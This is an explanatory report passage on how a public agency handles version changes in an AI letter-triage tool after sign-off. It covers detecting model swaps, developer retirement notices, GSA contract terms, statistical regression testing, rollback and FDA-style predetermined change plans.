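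People who later rely on the system need to know its faults as well. In September 1999, Britain's Post Office accepted Horizon, an accounting system for its branches, although trials had produced unexplained discrepancies in the accounts. The supplier had to meet agreed targets before the national rollout could resume in January. The Post Office then used Horizon's figures to prosecute hundreds of people who ran branches, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions. The conditions of acceptance covered the rollout but did not limit how anyone could use the figures afterwards. A permitted-use entry that barred using the figures as evidence of theft without an independent check might have spared many of those people.

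If evidence is missing because nobody has run the test, a small pilot with second readers is safer than acceptance with conditions, since the agency can still reject the tool. Some failures also follow no pattern that a restriction could target. If the tool's nine misses had been scattered among ordinary letters, typed and handwritten, the agency could have kept people safe only by having clerks read every unflagged letter the day it arrived. It would then be paying for a tool that saved its clerks hardly any work.

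## What happens to the sign-off when the model changes?

In the sign-off record for the letter tool, the head of claimant services allowed its use until 30 November or until the version changed, whichever came first. The version limit works only if the agency notices the change. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the supplier has since fixed the handwriting problem and that the tool now reads all the agency's post, missing about 2% of urgent letters and flagging about 10% of routine ones.

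### Noticing a change

| Change | Example | How the agency can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer replaces the model behind the tool | Model identifiers in the logs; the developer's retirement notices |
| New prompt or safety filter | The supplier adds a filter that blocks text about self-harm | Comparing the live configuration with a saved copy; counting refusals |
| New data source or tool | The tool starts reading case files as well as letters | Traces; the supplier's list of components |
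| Retraining | The supplier trains the model further on this year's letters | A checksum of the weights, if the agency has them; otherwise, rerunning fixed letters |
| Drift | A new benefit brings letters about unfamiliar problems | The share of letters flagged; labelled random samples |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. Retraining alters the weights, so the code changes too.

Checking the model identifier is the easiest way to detect a change, but identifiers can mislead. Some, such as "gemini-flash-latest", refer to whichever model is newest, and Google moved that one to a different model in January 2026 and again in May. Requesting an exact version is safer but not foolproof. On 8 October, Google announced that it was using Gemini 3.8 Flash to answer requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for only eight weeks. A tool that requested 3.7 by name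 would have kept working, but with a different model.

The agency can catch a model swap by sending the tool the same 100 letters every morning and comparing the verdicts with the previous day's. If a new version changes the verdict on 3% of letters like these, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 100 verdicts will change. Verdicts on letters close to the flagging threshold are the most likely to change. None of the 100 letters should come from the sealed test set.

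These fixed letters also help to tell a change in the tool from a change in the incoming post. If the tool's verdicts on them shift by more than the usual variation between runs, something in the system has changed. If those verdicts stay the same but the tool flags 220 live letters a week instead of 288, the post has probably changed.

The specialist who reads 300 unflagged letters a month provides some direct evidence of whether the tool is missing urgent letters more often, which the flag rate does not show. If the tool misses 2% of urgent letters, the month's sample has about a 30% chance of containing a missed one. If it misses 10%, the chance is about 83%. Finding one missed letter, or none, is therefore weak evidence about whether the miss rate has risen. When the flag rate changes but the results on the fixed letters do not, the agency should label a larger sample.

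### How long can a version stay fixed?

A supplier can keep the tool on the model version the agency accepted, but only until the developer retires that model. Developers release newer models quickly. Google, for example, released three successive versions of Gemini Flash between 21 July and 2 September 2026. Notices from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, show how much warning customers get before a model is retired.

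| Service for software developers | Notice before retirement | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for general models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | They fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail |
| Google's Gemini service | In 2026, from none in its release log to 103 days | A newer model often answers them |
| Microsoft's Azure | Retirement date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | The replacement answers them on standard plans, unless the customer has opted out |

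Actual notices do not always match the policy. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appear to be general models. Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days in its five dated notices in 2026, as promised, although Claude 2 customers got six months in 2025. On 18 September 2026, Google said its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google deprecated two of them on 2 November and began redirecting their requests to newer models on 1 December. Customers of Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, got two weeks' notice.

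For the letter tool, a failed request is better than an answer from an untested model, because the agency can send the letter to a clerk, provided it still has enough clerks. Automatically replacing the model suits a tool that drafts meeting notes, where an outage would be a bigger nuisance than a slightly different style.

The retirement date that matters to a buyer is often the one set by its supplier rather than by the model's developer. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that its coding assistant would drop Claude Opus 4.6 on 1 September, five months before the earliest date Anthropic might retire it. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* listed Claude Opus 5 for removal on 30 November 2026, while Anthropic plans to keep it until at least July 2027. Pioneer's *Changelog* gave customers of a smaller reseller three days' notice for several models. Dates can also differ within one company.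 In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asked why one Google service listed a retirement date in October 2026 and another listed none.

Staff who use a chat application may get less warning than firms that build on the same model. OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, but kept it available to software developers. Business customers could use it in their customised chatbots until April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

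When OpenAI retires a base model, it also retires the versions that customers have fine-tuned. From 6 January 2027, existing customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs through the self-service system. A supplier that fine-tuned an OpenAI model on benefit letters may therefore have to rebuild the tool by another method, and the agency would then be testing a substantially different product.

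Testing services can also shut down. Zava points out that OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5. A buyer using that service to test a replacement for Sonnet 4.5 would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a new model. The agency should keep its letters, labels and scoring rules on its own computers. It should also run the old model on all its test letters before the model is retired and save the outputs, because it cannot produce them later.

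### What GSA's clause adds

GSA's clause for language models gives federal buyers some time to test a replacement. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the March 2026 draft required contractors to provide the old and new models side by side for 30 days before discontinuing a major version, and 15 days for a minor one. In June, GSA changed this to require only "reasonable efforts", which another law firm, PilieroMazza, called far less burdensome. Zava reports that the final clause keeps that wording and both periods, and also covers the new model's documentation.

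Fifteen days is enough to rerun a few hundred stored letters, but it leaves little time to label new ones, adjust the prompts and test again. "Reasonable efforts" also gives an agency only a weak claim if it never gets the access. Some contractors could promise more. Microsoft commits to giving customers of its government cloud at least 30 days with both models, and will keep the old one available longer if necessary, but it reserves the right to retire a model sooner for security or compliance reasons.

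The contractor must separately notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes the model's output worse or less truthful. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the negative effects found. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that the June draft would also have required 30 days' notice before a planned material change. An agency that wants advance warning of such changes should require it in its order, because the seven-day period starts only when the contractor identifies the harm.

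This makes the duty weakest where the contractor tests least. If the contractor never measures recall on urgent letters, it may never notice when recall falls. The contractor could also argue that a new model with the same average score is no worse than the old one, even if the new model misses different letters.

The contractor's duties are weaker still when another firm controls the model's retirement. The contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice, and must use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. The agency would still have about seven weeks if the developer gave 60 days' notice, as Anthropic does, but could have as little as one week if it gave two, as Google did for Gemini 4 Argon.

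Contractors cannot make a developer keep a model running, but when choosing a model they can consider how much notice the developer gives before withdrawing one. They can also run an open-weight model on their own servers, where nobody else can withdraw it.

### Comparing the two models on the same letters

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether anything has got worse. The 600 or so urgent letters from the agency's acceptance test and pilot are a good starting point. Each model misses six of them, so both have a recall of 99%. The models can still differ on individual letters, so the letters fall into four groups.

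| | New model catches it | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model catches it | 589 | 5 |
| Old model misses it | 5 | 1 |

Five of the new model's six misses are letters that the old model caught. At that rate, about 42 people a year would lose a quick response, and a similar number would gain one. The agency might accept the update if the new misses are unrelated. If all five letters mention self-harm, a new safety filter may be blocking them, and the agency should refuse the update despite the equal score.

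To see why the disagreements decide the comparison, call the letters that only the new model misses *b*, those that only the old model misses *c*, and those that both miss *d*. Then

new misses − old misses = (*b* + *d*) − (*c* + *d*) = *b* − *c*.

McNemar's test compares the two models using only the letters on which they disagree, so the one letter both miss and the 589 both catch don't affect the result. If the models were equally good, each of the ten disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a five-to-five split is consistent with that. If the split had been nine to one against the new model, equally good models would produce a result at least that bad only about 1% of the time.

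It needs enough disagreements to work. With only four, even a four-to-none split against the new model would happen by chance one time in 16. As with Liang's gates, the agency should therefore require evidence that recall has fallen by no more than one percentage point. In the example, the agency can be 95% confident that any fall is below a limit of just under one point, so the new model passes. More disagreements make the estimate less certain, even when the two models' totals match. If the models had disagreed on 20 letters, split evenly, the limit would be about 1.3 points and the new model would fail.

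Some differences between the old and new models' outputs come from random variation between runs. The agency can measure this variation by running the old model twice and counting how often its outputs differ. Buyers used to reduce it by setting a model's "temperature", which controls its randomness, to zero. Anthropic's latest interface rejects that setting, and Google has deprecated it, so repeated runs matter more now.

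The choice of letters can also bias the comparison. Most live post that clerks have confirmed as urgent reached them quickly because the old model flagged it. The old model will do nearly perfectly on those letters, and any new model will look worse. The agency needs letters from samples in which people read every letter, whether or not the model flagged it, and should regularly replace some of them with recent ones.

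Before the test, the supplier should adjust the prompts and threshold to suit the new model, using letters that aren't in the test. A score of 0.3 from one model may not mean the same as 0.3 from another, so keeping the old threshold could make a better model look worse.

When both models are available at once, the agency can also compare them on live post, much as it compared the tool with its clerks in the shadow run. If the models disagree on 3% of 8,000 letters, a panel has to label only those 240 to find out which model catches more urgent letters and which raises more false alarms. Like the shadow run, this comparison doesn't reveal urgent letters that both sides miss, so the agency still needs its fully labelled set to check the 2% limit.

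### Rollout, rollback and re-acceptance

A new model that passes can still cause trouble in use, so the agency should introduce it gradually. In the first week, the model could handle 5% of the post, which is about 100 letters, only five of them urgent. That is enough to find lost letters, slow responses or a broken connection to the scanner, but five urgent letters are far too few to estimate the miss rate. Giving the model a quarter of the post for the next month adds about 100 urgent letters. If a second clerk reads the letters the model didn't flag, this will probably expose a model that misses 10% of urgent letters.

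Rollback means returning to the old version when the new one fails. It needs the old prompts, filters, search index and threshold as well as the old model, and someone should try it before the switch. Rollback becomes impossible once the developer retires the old model. With 60 days' notice, an agency that switches on day 25 has five weeks to roll back, while one that switches on day 59 has one day.

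Running a full acceptance test after every small change would take more effort than the tool saves, but treating every change as small would make the original sign-off meaningless. The agency could set its triggers like this:

| What has changed | Response |
|---|---|
| Servers or surrounding software, with no effect on the fixed letters | Record the change |
| Prompt, filter or threshold, or retraining on the same kinds of letter | Comparison of old and new on the retained letters; renewed authorisation to use |
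| New model, new data source or new kind of letter, or a failed comparison | Full acceptance test on fresh letters; both signatures |
| The post alone, with recall below the limit | Authorisation to use lapses until the risk owner reviews it |

In the last case, the supplier has delivered nothing new, so the contracting officer has nothing to accept. The head of claimant services decides whether clerks should go back to handling some of the letters, and the warranty determines who pays for a repair. If the supplier then retrains the tool to handle the new letters, the retraining counts as a change to the system and needs its own test.

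### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to an AI medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Each significant change would otherwise need a separate authorisation. For this advance approval, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking authorisation for each one, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains.

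The plan has to be specific enough to judge beforehand. "We will improve the model from time to time" would be too vague. For the letter tool, the plan might allow the supplier to retrain the existing model every quarter on newly labelled letters. The agency would then run both versions on its retained letters. The supplier could install the new version only if recall had fallen by no more than one percentage point, the false-alarm rate stayed below 10%, and no listed group did worse than its limit. Otherwise the old version would stay in service. Both signatories would approve the plan once, so nobody would have to negotiate a pass mark with a retirement date approaching.

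FDA approval of a plan does not replace local validation. A hospital that buys a device with such a plan should ask to see the plan, find out how it will learn of each update, and repeat its local checks.

These plans work best when the supplier controls the model. An integrator that relies on another firm's model cannot describe a successor that does not exist yet, but it can agree in advance on how the parties will test one, who pays for the test and what happens if the successor fails. Agreeing on the test in advance saves time, but a new model should still go through full re-acceptance.

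### When is it better to wait?

New models are often better, so keeping the version fixed can delay improvements. If a successor would halve the letter tool's miss rate from 2% to 1%, about four more urgent letters are missed for each month of delay. Adopting a model that misses 10% would mean about 33 more missed letters a month than with the current one. A month of testing is therefore worthwhile unless the agency already has strong evidence that the successor is good. After the first month or so, there is less reason to wait, because the letters missed during the delay keep adding up while further tests reveal less.

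An agency that refuses every upgrade will have to make one large upgrade when the developer retires the version it uses. Microsoft Tech Community recommends manual upgrades with explicit certification for high-risk systems, upgrades when the old version expires for important ones, and automatic upgrades to each new default for low-risk ones. The letter tool is high-risk. On Azure, a customer that turns off automatic upgrades keeps its version until retirement, when the service stops. By then, the agency must have chosen a replacement or arranged for clerks to take over.

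Security fixes are harder to delay, because an attacker can exploit a weakness the day it becomes known. Many do not require a new model. Microsoft, for example, keeps a released model's weights fixed and says its security patches to the surrounding software do not affect outputs. But a fix for prompt injection usually changes a filter, a prompt or the model itself, and any of these changes can alter the verdicts on ordinary letters.

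The agency could let the supplier make such a fix at once, provided the supplier tells the agency the same day. The agency would rerun its fixed set of letters that day and the full comparison within three working days. Until the tool passed, clerks would read every unflagged letter, which would take about six hours of work a day.
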